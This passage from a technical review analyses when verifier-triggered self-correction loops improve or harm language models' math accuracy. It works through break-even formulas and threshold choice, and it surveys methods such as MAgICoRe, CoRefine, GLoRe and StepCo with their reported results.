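| Wrong drafts flagged | 240 | 80 |
| Wrong drafts repaired | 72 | 24 |
| Correct drafts | 700 | 900 |
| Correct drafts flagged | 105 | 135 |
| Correct drafts spoiled | 42 | 54 |
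| Net change | +30 | −30 |

The same scorer adds 3 points in the first case and costs 3 points in the second. Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives the draft accuracy at which the loop breaks even:

$$p^* = \frac{tr}{tr+fb} = \frac{0.24}{0.24+0.06} = 0.80$$

Revising every draft means setting $t=f=1$. At $p=0.70$, this repairs 90 of every 1,000 drafts and spoils 280, which lowers accuracy by 19 percentage points. It would raise accuracy only if fewer than 43% of the drafts were correct to begin with.

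So a correction loop that helped last year's writer can harm this year's, even if nobody has touched the scorer. The other rates will not stay fixed either. A stronger writer may repair more and spoil less, but the errors it still makes are probably harder to detect, and its drafts may look unfamiliar to a scorer trained on the old ones. Another way to write the condition shows how good the scorer has to be:

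$$\frac{t}{f} > \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{b}{r}$$

With the repair and damage rates above, the detection rate must be at least 3.1 times the false-alarm rate at $p=0.70$, 12 times at $p=0.90$ and 25 times at $p=0.95$.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, published an equivalent formula for self-correction without a scorer. They measured how often a model keeps a correct answer when asked the question again, which is $1-fb$ in the notation used here, and how often it corrects a wrong one, which is $tr$. Two of their 11 models show how draft accuracy affects the result on GSM8K. Llama-3-8B spoiled 8.3% of its correct answers and corrected 44.9% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo spoiled only 3.2% and corrected 23.9%, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1% because it started with about 15 correct answers for every wrong one.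 With the same two rates and a starting accuracy of 71%, it would have gained almost 5 points.

### Estimating the five rates

To estimate the rates, a developer needs problems that have known answers and resemble those the system will be given. The writer drafts an answer to each problem, the scorer scores it, and the writer then revises every draft, including those the trigger would not have sent for revision. Revising every draft takes more compute, but the developer can then try any threshold on the stored results without running the models again.

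Such a pilot could produce the counts in the table for $p=0.70$, which give $p=700/1000$, $t=240/300$, $f=105/700$, $r=72/240$ and $b=42/105$. The net gain is 72 repaired drafts minus 42 spoiled ones, or 30 drafts, and its standard error is roughly the square root of the sum of the two counts, or about 11 drafts. The gain of 3 points therefore has a 95% interval of about 1 to 5 points. A pilot of 200 problems with the same rates would give an interval from about −2 to 8 points, which is too wide to show whether the loop helps or harms.

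Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, ran a pilot of this kind on 2,000 training problems from MATH, with Qwen3-4B as the writer. The revision prompt asked the writer to carry out at least two checks on its answer, such as substituting it back into the problem, and to change the answer only if a check failed. They then revised every draft on three other tests. Their published figures imply these rates:

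| Test | Draft accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate | Accuracy after revising everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, pilot | 78.9% | 65% | 1.5% | 91.4% |
| MATH500 | 59.0% | 46% | 3.7% | 75.5% |
| GSM8K | 93.4% | 19% | 1.3% | 93.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.5% | 8% | 7.8% | 72.3% |

The repair rate ranged from 8% to 65%, even though the model and prompt stayed the same. It differed considerably even between two samples of MATH problems. From a pilot on mathematics, we would have predicted a large gain on CommonsenseQA, but revision lowered the score there by 4 points, so each kind of task needs its own pilot.

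### Choosing the threshold

Raising the score below which the trigger fires catches more wrong drafts and also flags more correct ones. The next table shows the trade-off for an invented scorer, with the repair and damage rates held at 0.30 and 0.40:

| Revise if the lowest step score is below | $t$ | $f$ | Change at $p=0.50$ | Change at $p=0.70$ | Change at $p=0.90$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.03 | +6.9 | +3.7 | +0.4 |
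| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.15 | +9.0 | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.40 | +5.5 | −3.1 | −11.7 |
| Revise everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | −5.0 | −19.0 | −33.0 |

A threshold of 0.5 is best for the weakest writer. For the other two, 0.2 is better, although it misses half the errors. If a loop has become harmful because the writer improved, lowering the threshold can therefore sometimes fix it without a new scorer.

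The best threshold follows from a decision about a single draft. If a draft is correct with probability $q$, revising it helps on average when $(1-q)\,r > q\,b$, which is the same as

$$q < \frac{r}{r+b}$$

With $r=0.30$ and $b=0.40$, only drafts with less than a 43% chance of being correct are worth revising. With the rates from the MATH pilot, the limit is about 98%, so almost any doubt justifies a check, while on CommonsenseQA the limit is about 49%. The rule needs a calibrated probability that the whole draft is correct, and the lowest step score usually isn't one. It also assumes that the repair and damage rates don't vary between drafts, although a draft that scores 0.1 may be harder to repair than one that scores 0.4. Trying each threshold on pilot data avoids both assumptions.

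Dip and colleagues chose their threshold that way. They trained small models to predict whether revision would repair a draft, since flagging a wrong draft is pointless if the writer can't fix it. On held-out problems they then picked the threshold that gave the highest final accuracy, and broke ties in favour of fewer tokens. For their main model this was 0.023, far from the conventional 0.5. (The number isn't a probability, because training gave extra weight to the rare repairs.)

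With this trigger, the writer revised 48% of its MATH500 drafts and reached 76.3% accuracy, compared with 75.5% when it revised every draft. That difference is within chance, but the share of problems on which revision made a correct answer wrong fell from 2.2% to 1.0%, a larger drop than chance would explain. On GSM8K, the writer revised only 3% of drafts, which raised accuracy from 93.4% to 94.5% without making any correct answers wrong.

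Much of the trigger's success came from recognising unfinished drafts. The writer had a limit of 4,096 tokens, which 45% of its MATH500 drafts reached. On GSM8K, only 38 of 1,319 drafts reached it, and revising those raised their accuracy from 16% to 53%. Revising all the complete drafts lowered their accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%. A simple formula based on features such as the draft's length and whether it was finished did nearly as well as the trained language models. Raising the first draft's limit to 8,192 tokens worked about as well as selective revision on both tests and used fewer tokens in total. Checking for truncated drafts is therefore worthwhile before training a trigger.

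The wording of the revision prompt can also act like a threshold. When Yang and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to look for mistakes, it corrected 48.7% of its wrong answers on average across three tests, up from 29.3% with a neutral prompt, but it also spoiled 32.2% of its correct answers, up from 9.1%. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered both rates. Neither prompt made the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

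### MAgICoRe: two tests on a group of drafts

A trigger can also depend on many drafts for the same problem. In *MAGICORE*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2024) have a language model produce 40 drafts and revise them only if the drafts fail two tests. The method uses two ready-made scorers with 7 billion parameters each, an outcome reward model from the InternLM family and Math-Shepherd as the process reward model. A draft's process score is the product of its step scores.

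The first test checks the quality of the majority answer. The program groups the drafts by final answer and takes the largest group. That group passes if its average score is at least as high as the average over all 40 drafts.

The second test asks whether the scores favour one answer clearly. Each answer $i$ gets a share $w_i$ of the total score, equal to the summed scores of its drafts divided by the summed scores of all drafts. The program then computes the entropy of these shares and turns it into a confidence value:

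$$H = -\sum_i w_i \log w_i, \qquad C = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(1-H)}}$$

The drafts pass if $C \ge 0.5$, which happens when $H \le 1$. With natural logarithms, two equally strong answers give $H=0.69$ and pass, while three give $H=1.10$ and fail. Chen and colleagues describe 0.5 as a natural threshold that needs no tuning, but using it means choosing an entropy limit of 1, and a pilot might show that another limit works better.

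The pencil problem from the first section can illustrate both tests, with invented scores for one scorer:

| Final answer | Drafts | Average score | Total score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 16 | 0.30 | 4.8 | 0.30 |
| 21 | 12 | 0.60 | 7.2 | 0.45 |
| 14 | 8 | 0.40 | 3.2 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.05 |

The majority answer, 26, has an average score of 0.30, below the 0.40 average for all drafts, so it fails the first test. The entropy of the shares is 1.19, which gives a confidence of 0.41, so the drafts also fail the second test. MAgICoRe runs each test with each of the two scorers and counts the test as passed only if both runs pass.

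If the drafts pass either test, MAgICoRe doesn't revise them. It adds up the scores of the drafts that gave each answer and returns the answer with the largest total. In the example, this weighted vote would choose 21, the correct answer, even though more drafts gave 26.

If both tests fail, the language model, which wrote the 40 drafts as solver, acts as reviewer and then as refiner. As reviewer, it sees a draft with the process score printed after each step as a mark out of ten. It is prompted to look closely at steps marked below 6, explain the errors and suggest fixes without writing a new solution. As refiner, it reads the draft and the feedback and rewrites the whole solution.

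MAgICoRe produces 40 revisions alongside the 40 originals and keeps the 40 that the outcome reward model scores highest. Chen and colleagues use this model because the process reward model's scores have already shaped the feedback. If the process reward model wrongly gives a sound step a low score, the refiner may change the step for the worse, and the same model would then score the worse version higher. The process scores still count in the two tests and in the final vote, so the separation is only partial. MAgICoRe can repeat the procedure, and the main experiments use up to three rounds.

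#### Results

Chen and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, SVAMP, 500 problems from MATH, and the mathematics questions in MMLU and the SAT. They compared it with best-of-120, which used the outcome reward model, and with majority voting over 120 drafts. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Writer and test | Best-of-120 | Majority voting, 120 drafts | MAgICoRe, one round | MAgICoRe, three rounds |
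|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 62.6 | 63.0 | 67.3 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 41.4 | 40.6 | 46.0 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, SVAMP | 88.7 | 89.8 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 90.1 | 90.3 | 91.1 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, SAT | 72.4 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 78.2 |
| GPT-3.5, MATH | 50.6 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 58.6 |
| GPT-3.5, average of all five | 77.3 | 77.1 | 80.3 | 80.9 |

On MATH, three rounds beat best-of-120 by 6.4 points with Llama-3-8B and by 8.0 with GPT-3.5. The gains were smallest on GSM8K and SVAMP, where sampling alone already solved about nine in ten problems. In another baseline, Llama-3-8B revised many drafts without scores before a majority vote. Its best average over the five tests was 70.2%, no better than voting without revision.

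One round used an average of about 55 drafts and revisions per problem. Since every problem starts with 40 drafts, the trigger must have sent about three in eight problems to revision. This count excludes the reviewer's feedback and the scoring, which matter for a full comparison of compute.

#### What the trigger contributed

Chen and colleagues also ran one round with parts of the method removed or replaced. These results are for Llama-3-8B:

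| Version | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote, no revision | 64.7 | 44.0 |
| Revise every problem | 60.9 | 38.8 |
| Revise if the majority answer scores poorly | 66.4 | 43.6 |
| Revise if no answer stands out | 66.1 | 44.2 |
| Revise if the model labels the problem hard | 65.2 | 45.0 |
| Revise if both tests fail | 67.3 | 46.0 |

Revising every problem lowered accuracy on MATH by 5.2 points compared with the weighted vote, while selective revision raised it by 2.0. Requiring both tests to fail flags fewer problems than using either test alone, and it gave the best result on both benchmarks. On MATH, however, each test alone did worse than asking Llama-3-8B whether the problem was hard.

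In the table, one round of MAgICoRe beat best-of-120 on MATH by 4.6 points. The weighted vote without revision accounts for 2.6 of those points, and revision added the other 2.0, or 10 problems out of 500.

The step scores seem to have helped the reviewer, though the differences are small. Replacing them with random numbers lowered accuracy on MATH from 46.0% to 43.8%, below the weighted vote. Accuracy was 45.2% when the reviewer received only the outcome score and 44.4% when it received no scores. Combining the feedback and the rewrite in one prompt gave 44.8%. Math-Shepherd is weak at locating errors, so the effect might have been larger with a better process reward model.

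In one published failure, a revision spoiled a correct answer. The problem asked for a program's total downloads over three months, with 60 in the first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer in the third than in the second. The draft correctly added 60, 180 and 126 to get 366. The process reward model gave the last step 6 out of 10, and the reviewer found no error but suggested writing out the sum more explicitly. The refiner then applied the reduction twice and answered 258. Allowing the reviewer to reply "no change needed" would reduce such errors.

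The two tests respond to difficulty more than to error. When Chen and colleagues excluded medium-difficulty problems from MATH, 86% of the problems the tests marked as hard were also rated hard by people. But a model can solve a hard problem correctly, and 40 drafts can give the same wrong answer to an easy one. If the reward models also score that answer highly, MAgICoRe will return it without revision.

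The conference version, *MAgICoRe* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), extends the evaluation to seven datasets with the same two writer models. Both are now old, and a current model's damage and repair rates could be quite different.

### The writer's own confidence as a trigger

A trigger doesn't have to use a reward model. CoRefine, which Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*, uses the probabilities that the writer computes anyway as it produces each token. Its confidence at position $i$ is

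$$C_i = -\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20}\log P_i(j)$$

where $P_i(1),\dots,P_i(20)$ are the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. The value is high when one token dominates, because the other 19 are then very improbable. If the top token has a probability of 0.99 and the other 19 share the remaining 0.01, the confidence is 7.2. If all 20 have a probability of 0.05, it is 3.0.

CoRefine averages these values over 16 equal stretches of the draft. A small neural network with about 211,000 parameters takes the 16 averages as input and selects one of three actions: accept the answer, have the writer recheck its reasoning, or have it try a different approach. Jin and colleagues trained a separate network for each writer. They labelled every correct draft "accept" and labelled wrong drafts mainly by which kind of new attempt later succeeded.

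Whether low confidence indicates a wrong draft depends on where in the draft it is measured. In the last 30% of a draft, DeepSeek-8B's confidence averaged 17.0 on correct drafts and 15.5 on wrong ones. In the first 30%, confidence was slightly higher on wrong drafts than on correct ones, and the gap was larger for Qwen3-32B. A rule that stopped drafts with low early confidence would therefore have stopped correct drafts more often than wrong ones.

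By a rough calculation from the validation results, DeepSeek-8B's controller flagged about 63% of wrong drafts and 3.5% of correct ones, while Qwen3-32B's flagged about 85% and 15%. With the repair and damage rates from the earlier example, DeepSeek-8B's controller would break even at a draft accuracy of about 93%, and Qwen3-32B's at about 81%. DeepSeek-8B's controller would thus be safer for a strong writer, even though it misses more errors. Jin and colleagues call revising correct drafts harmless, which is true only if the damage rate is close to zero.

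They tested CoRefine on four mathematics contests. The last two columns compare its cost with that of a majority vote over 20 drafts:

| Writer and contest | First draft | CoRefine | Vote of 20 | Vote of 512 | Tokens | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 82.0 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 85.3 | −79% | −12% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 77.4 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 82.0 | −77% | −43% |
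| DeepSeek-8B, BRUMO 2025 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 91.3 | 92.0 | −78% | −19% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.0 | 81.3 | 72.6 | 69.3 | −58% | −36% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 80.7 | 89.3 | 86.0 | 85.4 | −95% | +38% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 70.7 | 82.7 | 82.6 | 80.7 | −87% | −43% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 78.7 | 86.7 | 90.7 | 92.6 | −86% | −19% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 52.0 | 64.7 | 61.3 | 63.3 | −62% | +35% |

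CoRefine improved on the first draft in all four contests and roughly matched or beat the vote of 20 in three, but fell 4 to 5 points short of the vote on BRUMO. Each contest has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Jin and colleagues trained the controllers on drafts for 30% of the problems in these contests and set the other 70% aside for evaluation. Some of their results cover all 30 problems in each contest, so the training and evaluation problems may overlap.

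The paper's best-known figure, a 190-fold reduction in attempts, comes from dividing 512 drafts by CoRefine's average of about 2.7 attempts. But attempts use different numbers of tokens, because a second attempt has to read a summary of the first, and hard problems need more and longer attempts. Measured in tokens, the reduction relative to 512 drafts ranged from 62-fold to 286-fold. Voting over 512 drafts is also a weak baseline, since it often did worse than voting over 20. Running time fell much less than token use, and rose in two cases, because a computer can produce 20 independent drafts at once but a revision has to wait for the draft before it.

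Another published figure, 92.6% accuracy when the controller was confident enough to stop, is for CoRefine Tree, a variant that starts with several drafts and branches from those that need more work. The figure covers the 94 of 120 problems on which at least half of the controller's decisions were to accept.

High confidence can stop indicating a correct answer when a model faces a new kind of task. Adding the option "insufficient information" to 205 biology questions reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 38.5% to 3.4%, because it nearly always chose that option. The models were more confident when they declined to answer than when they answered correctly, so discarding low-confidence drafts didn't help. A controller retrained for this task raised accuracy to 16.3%, still below the 20% expected from random guessing.

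This trigger adds almost no computation compared with a reward model, but it needs access to the writer's token probabilities and doesn't identify which step is faulty. When the controller calls for a recheck, the writer receives roughly the last 800 tokens of its earlier reasoning and a general instruction to look for weak points, so it has to find the error itself.

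## Finding the faulty step and rewriting from it

Once the trigger fires, the loop determines how much of the draft to keep. If it can find the first error, it can keep the steps before it, so the language model doesn't have to get them right again. In a long solution, this can raise the chance of success more than several complete new attempts would.

### A ten-step calculation

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the writer gets each step right with probability 0.7 if the earlier ones are right. One answer is correct with probability $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%. At least one of four independent answers is correct with probability $1-(1-0.028)^4$, or 10.8%, so best-of-4 can't do better than that.

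Now let a perfect checker inspect each step as soon as the writer produces it, and allow up to four tries per step. All four tries fail with probability $0.3^4$, or 0.8%, so the chance of completing the solution is

$$(1-0.3^4)^{10} = 0.92$$

The writer produces about 14 steps per problem this way, compared with 40 for four complete answers. Reaching 92% coverage with complete answers would take about 90 of them.

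A checker that accepts some wrong steps does much worse, because its errors compound. If it accepts every right step and a fifth of the wrong ones, the share of accepted steps that are right is $0.7/(0.7+0.3\times0.2)$, or 92.1%. Even with unlimited tries, only $0.921^{10}$, or 44%, of the solutions are correct. Rejecting right steps does much less harm. A checker that rejects a fifth of the right steps but accepts no wrong ones still lets the writer reach a correct solution, after writing about 18 steps instead of 14.

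A correction loop checks finished drafts, so it wastes more work than checking each step as it is written. If step 3 of a ten-step draft is wrong, the writer has already written seven more steps that depend on it before the checker finds the error. With a perfect checker and no limit on revisions, a loop that always rewrites from the first error produces an average of about 34 steps across the first draft and 4.3 revisions. With a limit of five revisions, it succeeds 72% of the time.

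### A formal guarantee and its assumptions

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, prove a general result of this kind. They call a writer $\alpha$-good for a problem if, after any correct partial solution that it produces, its next step is correct with probability at least $\alpha$. Such a writer might complete an $L$-step solution with a probability of only $\alpha^L$. In their procedure, the writer proposes a step, a learned checker accepts or rejects it, and after a rejection the writer tries again, up to about

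$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{L}{\delta}$$

times per step. Here $\delta$ limits the risk of running out of tries, in which case the system answers "I don't know". If $\alpha = 0.1$ and the solution has ten steps, a writer that only just meets the condition succeeds alone once in ten billion attempts. With a perfect checker, 53 tries per step keep the risk of running out below 5%. The result also covers a group of writers, as long as at least one of them is good enough at each step.

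The theorem limits wrong answers and non-answers separately. Suppose the writer is $\alpha$-good for a fraction $\gamma$ of problems, and the checker wrongly accepts a step on at most a fraction $\epsilon_s$ of problems and wrongly rejects one on at most $\epsilon_c$. The system then gives a wrong answer on at most a fraction $\epsilon_s$ of problems and answers "I don't know" on at most $(1-\gamma)+\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s+\delta$. Wrong rejections can therefore lead to more "I don't know" responses, but they don't directly cause wrong answers, because every replacement step has to pass the checker too. A correction loop that returns its revisions unchecked doesn't have this protection.

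Two of the assumptions are strong. The set of checkers available to the training procedure must include a perfect one, and training needs an expert who can label the steps. The writer must also be able to complete every correct partial solution it produces, so "correct" has to mean making progress as well as being logically valid. A writer that can't divide violates this condition as soon as it writes a valid step that requires division.

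Balcan and colleagues also show why the checker's training data matters. They construct a writer that behaves differently after the checker wrongly rejects a correct step. A checker trained only on a perfect checker's interactions with the writer gets no examples of this behaviour. It may then accept wrong steps far more often than a checker that learned from the consequences of its own decisions. This is a reason to include revisions as well as first drafts in a scorer's training data.

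### Choosing where to start

The usual rule, as in the pencil example, is to rewrite from the first step that scores below a threshold such as 0.5. Gan and colleagues identify the first error on ProcessBench in the same way.

Starting too late is worse than starting too early. Suppose the first error in the ten-step problem is in step 7:

| Rewrite from | Steps to get right | Chance of a correct revision |
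|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 10 | 2.8% |
| Step 5 | 6 | 11.8% |
| Step 7 | 4 | 24.0% |
| Step 8 | 3 | 0%, unless the writer also fixes step 7 |

A threshold also works badly if the scorer gives low scores to every step of a hard problem. If four steps scored 0.45, 0.43, 0.44 and 0.08, for example, a threshold of 0.5 would flag the first step, although the sharp fall at the fourth is a better sign of an error. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives a mathematics example in which the score stayed high through two correct steps and fell sharply at the third, which contained the error. Token-by-token scores also showed where in that step the mistake occurred. A rule based on the largest fall might suit scorers trained on soft labels, because those labels are often low for sound steps in hard problems.

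Some scorers may react late. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses a scorer that lags one step behind, so its score shows whether the previous step was good but doesn't help in choosing the current one. In a correction loop, such a scorer would flag the step after the error, and rewriting from there would leave the error in place.

VGB is a sampling method that sometimes erases steps instead of adding them, with probabilities that depend on the scores, so it can undo a step that it should not have accepted. In tests on bracket sequences and Python test cases, it matched the intended distribution of outputs better than simpler sampling methods did. A correction loop could similarly go back one or two steps further whenever a revision from the flagged step fails.

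Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, found that leading language models struggled to locate the first error in students' solutions even when given a reference solution.

### Training models to revise

For *GLoRe*, Havrilla and colleagues trained separate models for global and local revision. Each global training example paired a failed solution with a correct solution to the same question. For local revision, they reused the continuations they had sampled to train their stepwise scorer. They took a failed solution, found the first step from which no continuation had succeeded, and paired the solution with a successful continuation from the step before. They put a special marker in front of the faulty step to show the model where to begin.

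In the pencil problem, the marker would go before "150 ÷ 6 = 30", and the training target would continue from the 150 pencils with 25 and then 21. At inference time, the program placed the marker before the first step that scored 0.5 or less.

The models had learned how to revise but were poor judges of when to do it. When Havrilla and colleagues had them revise every draft and kept every revision, global revision lowered the 7B model's accuracy on GSM8K and raised accuracy by at most one percentage point in the other cases. Local revision did somewhat better, probably because the marker for the faulty step also indicated that there was an error. When the models revised only the wrong drafts, overall accuracy rose by an average of 10 points on GSM8K and 8 on SVAMP.

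The next table gives the percentage of wrong drafts that revision made correct:

| Method | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | SVAMP, 7B | SVAMP, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global revision | 20.3 | 28.1 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Local, outcome reward model finds the step | 18.2 | 26.2 | 9.0 | 22.9 |
| Local, stepwise scorer finds the step | 21.1 | 28.3 | 11.0 | 23.7 |
| Global or local, with the stepwise scorer | 28.0 | 41.2 | 19.0 | 37.0 |

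With the 13B model on GSM8K, each method repaired 28% of the wrong drafts, and at least one of them repaired 41%. About 15% were repaired by both, so each method repaired about 13% that the other missed. Part of the gain from using both probably comes from having two attempts, since a second global revision would also have repaired some more drafts.

Using the stepwise scorer instead of the outcome reward model raised the local repair rate by 1 to 3 points. On SVAMP, local revision repaired fewer drafts than global revision. SVAMP problems are short, so the drafts contain little correct work to keep.

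Havrilla and colleagues had the outcome reward model rank the draft, the global revision and the local revision to choose a final answer. This raised the 13B model's accuracy on GSM8K from 53% to 65%. Choosing the best of three independent answers was about 8 points less accurate on GSM8K but much more competitive on SVAMP. A perfect choice among the draft and the two revisions would have reached about 72% on GSM8K, so the ranking missed more than a third of the possible gain.

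In the comparison, each method produced three answers per question, but the methods did not use equal resources. The revision models needed their own training and had to process the draft as well as the question.

### When a fresh start is better

Local revision was no better than global revision, even though it has more information. One reason is that the scorer sometimes marks the wrong step. Havrilla and colleagues add that a valid step can still lead the revising model towards something it does badly. If a draft has set up a division by a fraction, and the model usually gets such divisions wrong, it may do better with global revision, which lets it write a new solution that avoids division. Local revision commits it to the existing approach.

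In the ten-step calculation, keeping correct steps always helps because the language model is equally good at every step. Real models are not, so starting again can be better. If a model has a 20% chance of finishing correctly from the last correct step and a 40% chance from the question alone, it should start again, even if the reward model has located the error perfectly.

An outcome reward model could help decide whether to continue from the last sound step or start over, because its scores reflect the chance of success for the particular model generating the solution. If the score after the last sound step is lower than the score for the question alone, starting over is probably better.

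*LEMMA* (2025) pairs mistaken solutions with correct ones that either fix the error or start over. It uses fewer than 90,000 examples to train a model to correct itself as it writes, without a separate scorer.

### StepCo: prompting a model to revise from a given step

*Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduced StepCo, which trains only the scorer and uses an ordinary language model to make the revisions. It therefore also works with models that are available only through a paid interface.

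#### Training and procedure

The scorer is a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. Wu and colleagues produced its training data by having GPT-3.5-Turbo solve problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets. At each step they prompted it twice, once with examples of correct reasoning and once with examples containing errors, so each partial solution branched in two and the branches formed a tree. They labelled each step with the share of final answers below it in the tree that were correct. They collected about 34,000 labelled steps and trained the scorer to minimise the squared difference between its scores and the labels.

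If every error prompt produced a fatal error, only one in eight answers reached from a sound step with three steps left would be correct, and the step's label would be 0.125. In practice, error prompts often produce correct steps, so the labels are higher, but a score of 0.5 still doesn't mean that a step has an even chance of being sound.

The writer drafts its answer with tags around each step, and the scorer scores each step. If any step scores below 0.5, the program sends the writer the question, the whole draft and the score of the first such step. The prompt asks the writer to revise from that step onward, leave the earlier steps unchanged and make a correct answer more likely, but it doesn't explain what is wrong. The loop stops when every step scores at least 0.5. If that hasn't happened after five rounds, the program returns the latest version. The program never compares a revision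 with the previous version, and it never checks for errors before the step it flagged in the previous round. If the first revision starts after the actual error, later rounds can't go back to fix it.

One published example shows what can happen when the scorer flags the wrong step. George spends money on chips and candy bars, and the task is to find how many candy bars he buys. In step 2 of the draft, the writer confused the money he had left with the money he had spent, and concluded that he had started with $500. The scorer gave this step 0.56, just above the threshold, and flagged step 3 instead. The first revision kept the $500 and gave an answer of 664 candy bars. In the next round, the writer ignored the instruction to keep the earlier steps, started again from step 1 and reached the correct answer of 5. But one step in this version wrongly stated that George had started with $4.95,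 and the scorer rated that step 0.997.

#### Results

Wu and colleagues tested StepCo on eight sets of mathematics problems, with models from 2023 and 2024. Best-of-10 used the same scorer and picked the answer with the highest average step score. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Writer and test | Single answer | Vote of 10 | Best-of-10 | StepCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, average of eight | 86.7 | 91.4 | 91.7 | 94.1 |
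| GPT-4o, MATH500 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 94.6 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 96.4 |
| GPT-3.5, average of eight | 72.9 | 79.8 | 80.1 | 84.7 |
| GPT-3.5, MATH500 | 37.9 | 39.5 | 42.1 | 56.9 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 78.6 | 84.6 | 85.3 | 87.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, average of eight | 73.5 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH500 | 21.0 | 36.0 | 34.8 | 36.2 |

With GPT-4o, StepCo averaged 92.3% after one round of revision, slightly above best-of-10. Most of the gain on MATH500 came from hard problems. At the highest difficulty level, StepCo solved 61.2% and best-of-10 solved 53.7%, while at the lowest level both solved 90.7%.

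The largest gain in the table, for GPT-3.5 on MATH500, calls for some caution. Voting over ten answers raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy there by 15 points but GPT-3.5's by less than 2, so the GPT-3.5 baseline looks unusually weak. Wu and colleagues also compared nine thresholds on MATH500 itself, and 0.5 worked best. With Llama-3-8B, StepCo solved only one more of the 500 problems than voting.

On GSM8K with GPT-3.5, StepCo corrected 64% of the wrong first answers (13.7% of all answers) and made 6.7% of the right ones wrong (5.3% of all answers). By the break-even formula from the previous section, a writer with these rates would lose accuracy if more than about 90% of its first answers were correct. GPT-4o started at 94.6% and still improved, so its rates must have been better. A standard self-correction prompt without a scorer corrected 9.5% of all GPT-3.5 answers and made 14.5% wrong.

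#### How much did the location contribute?

Wu and colleagues also built a global version, PathCo, which uses the same scorer but has the writer revise the whole solution. With GPT-3.5, it reached 47.7% on MATH500, compared with StepCo's 56.9%, and 86.1% on GSM8K, compared with 87.0%. The two methods also differ in when they revise. PathCo does so only when the average step score is below the threshold, and good early steps can keep the average above it despite an error. PathCo would return the wrong pencil draft unchanged, for example, because its average score is 0.54. Some of StepCo's advantage therefore probably comes from catching more wrong drafts.

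When Math-Shepherd, which is weak at locating errors on ProcessBench, replaced StepCo's own scorer, GPT-3.5's average over the eight tests fell by only 0.9 points, to 83.8%. Knowing roughly where the error is may be enough for much of the gain, at least when the model rewriting the solution can see the whole draft and is allowed to ignore the suggested starting point.

#### The token count

Wu and colleagues report that, with GPT-4o, StepCo used 77.8% fewer tokens than best-of-10, which is equivalent to generating about 2.2 answers per question instead of ten. Most of this reduction could come from stopping early. Best-of-10 always generates ten answers, even when the first is correct and scores highly, while StepCo stops as soon as every step passes.

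A sampler could also stop early, without revising anything. If 80% of first drafts passed the scorer and the program drew five new answers for each of the other questions, it would generate an average of two answers per question, 80% fewer than best-of-10. Comparing StepCo with such a sampler would show what revision contributes. Best-of-2 would match StepCo's token use more closely than best-of-10, but it isn't a good substitute for this sampler because it generates as many answers for easy questions as for hard ones.

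The paper doesn't define token consumption or specify whether it includes the scorer's tokens. Leaving them out may not favour StepCo much, since best-of-10 has ten answers to score. Leaving out the generating model's input tokens would be more of a concern, because each revision prompt contains the question and the previous solution, while a new sample needs only the question. A general comparison of compute has to count both input and output tokens.

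Wu and colleagues argue that repeated sampling fails because a model repeats the same mistakes, but all ten answers were wrong in only 21.2% of the best-of-10 failures they examined. In most of the others, the scorer must have ranked a wrong answer above a correct one. Ranking answers by their average step score may have contributed to this, for the same reason that PathCo's trigger can miss an error.

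### Rewriting in the middle of a text

Ordinary language models write from left to right, so correcting a faulty passage also means rewriting everything after it. A masked diffusion language model instead starts with a row of masked positions and fills in several at a time, using the text on both sides. A program can therefore mask the faulty passage again and have the model refill it without discarding what follows.

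Mounier and Ideahpour (2025), in *Review, Remask, Refine (R3)*, combined a model of this kind, LLaDA-8B, with a 7B process reward model from the Qwen2.5-Math family. Neither model needed further training. LLaDA writes 16 blocks of 32 tokens each, and after every $K$ blocks the scorer rates the latest $K$. If any of them scores below 0.8, the program masks part of the text. For a block with score $S_b$, it computes

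$$q_b = e^{-10 S_b}, \qquad P_b = 0.01 + 0.99\,\frac{q_b - q_{\min}}{q_{\max}-q_{\min}}$$

and masks a share $0.8\,P_b$ of the tokens. LLaDA then produces five candidate replacements, and the scorer picks the best. According to the description, the original stays if no candidate improves on it, although the published pseudocode always replaces it.

The formula compares blocks with one another, so the lowest-scoring block always loses 80% of its tokens. If each step of the pencil draft were one block, the shares would be:

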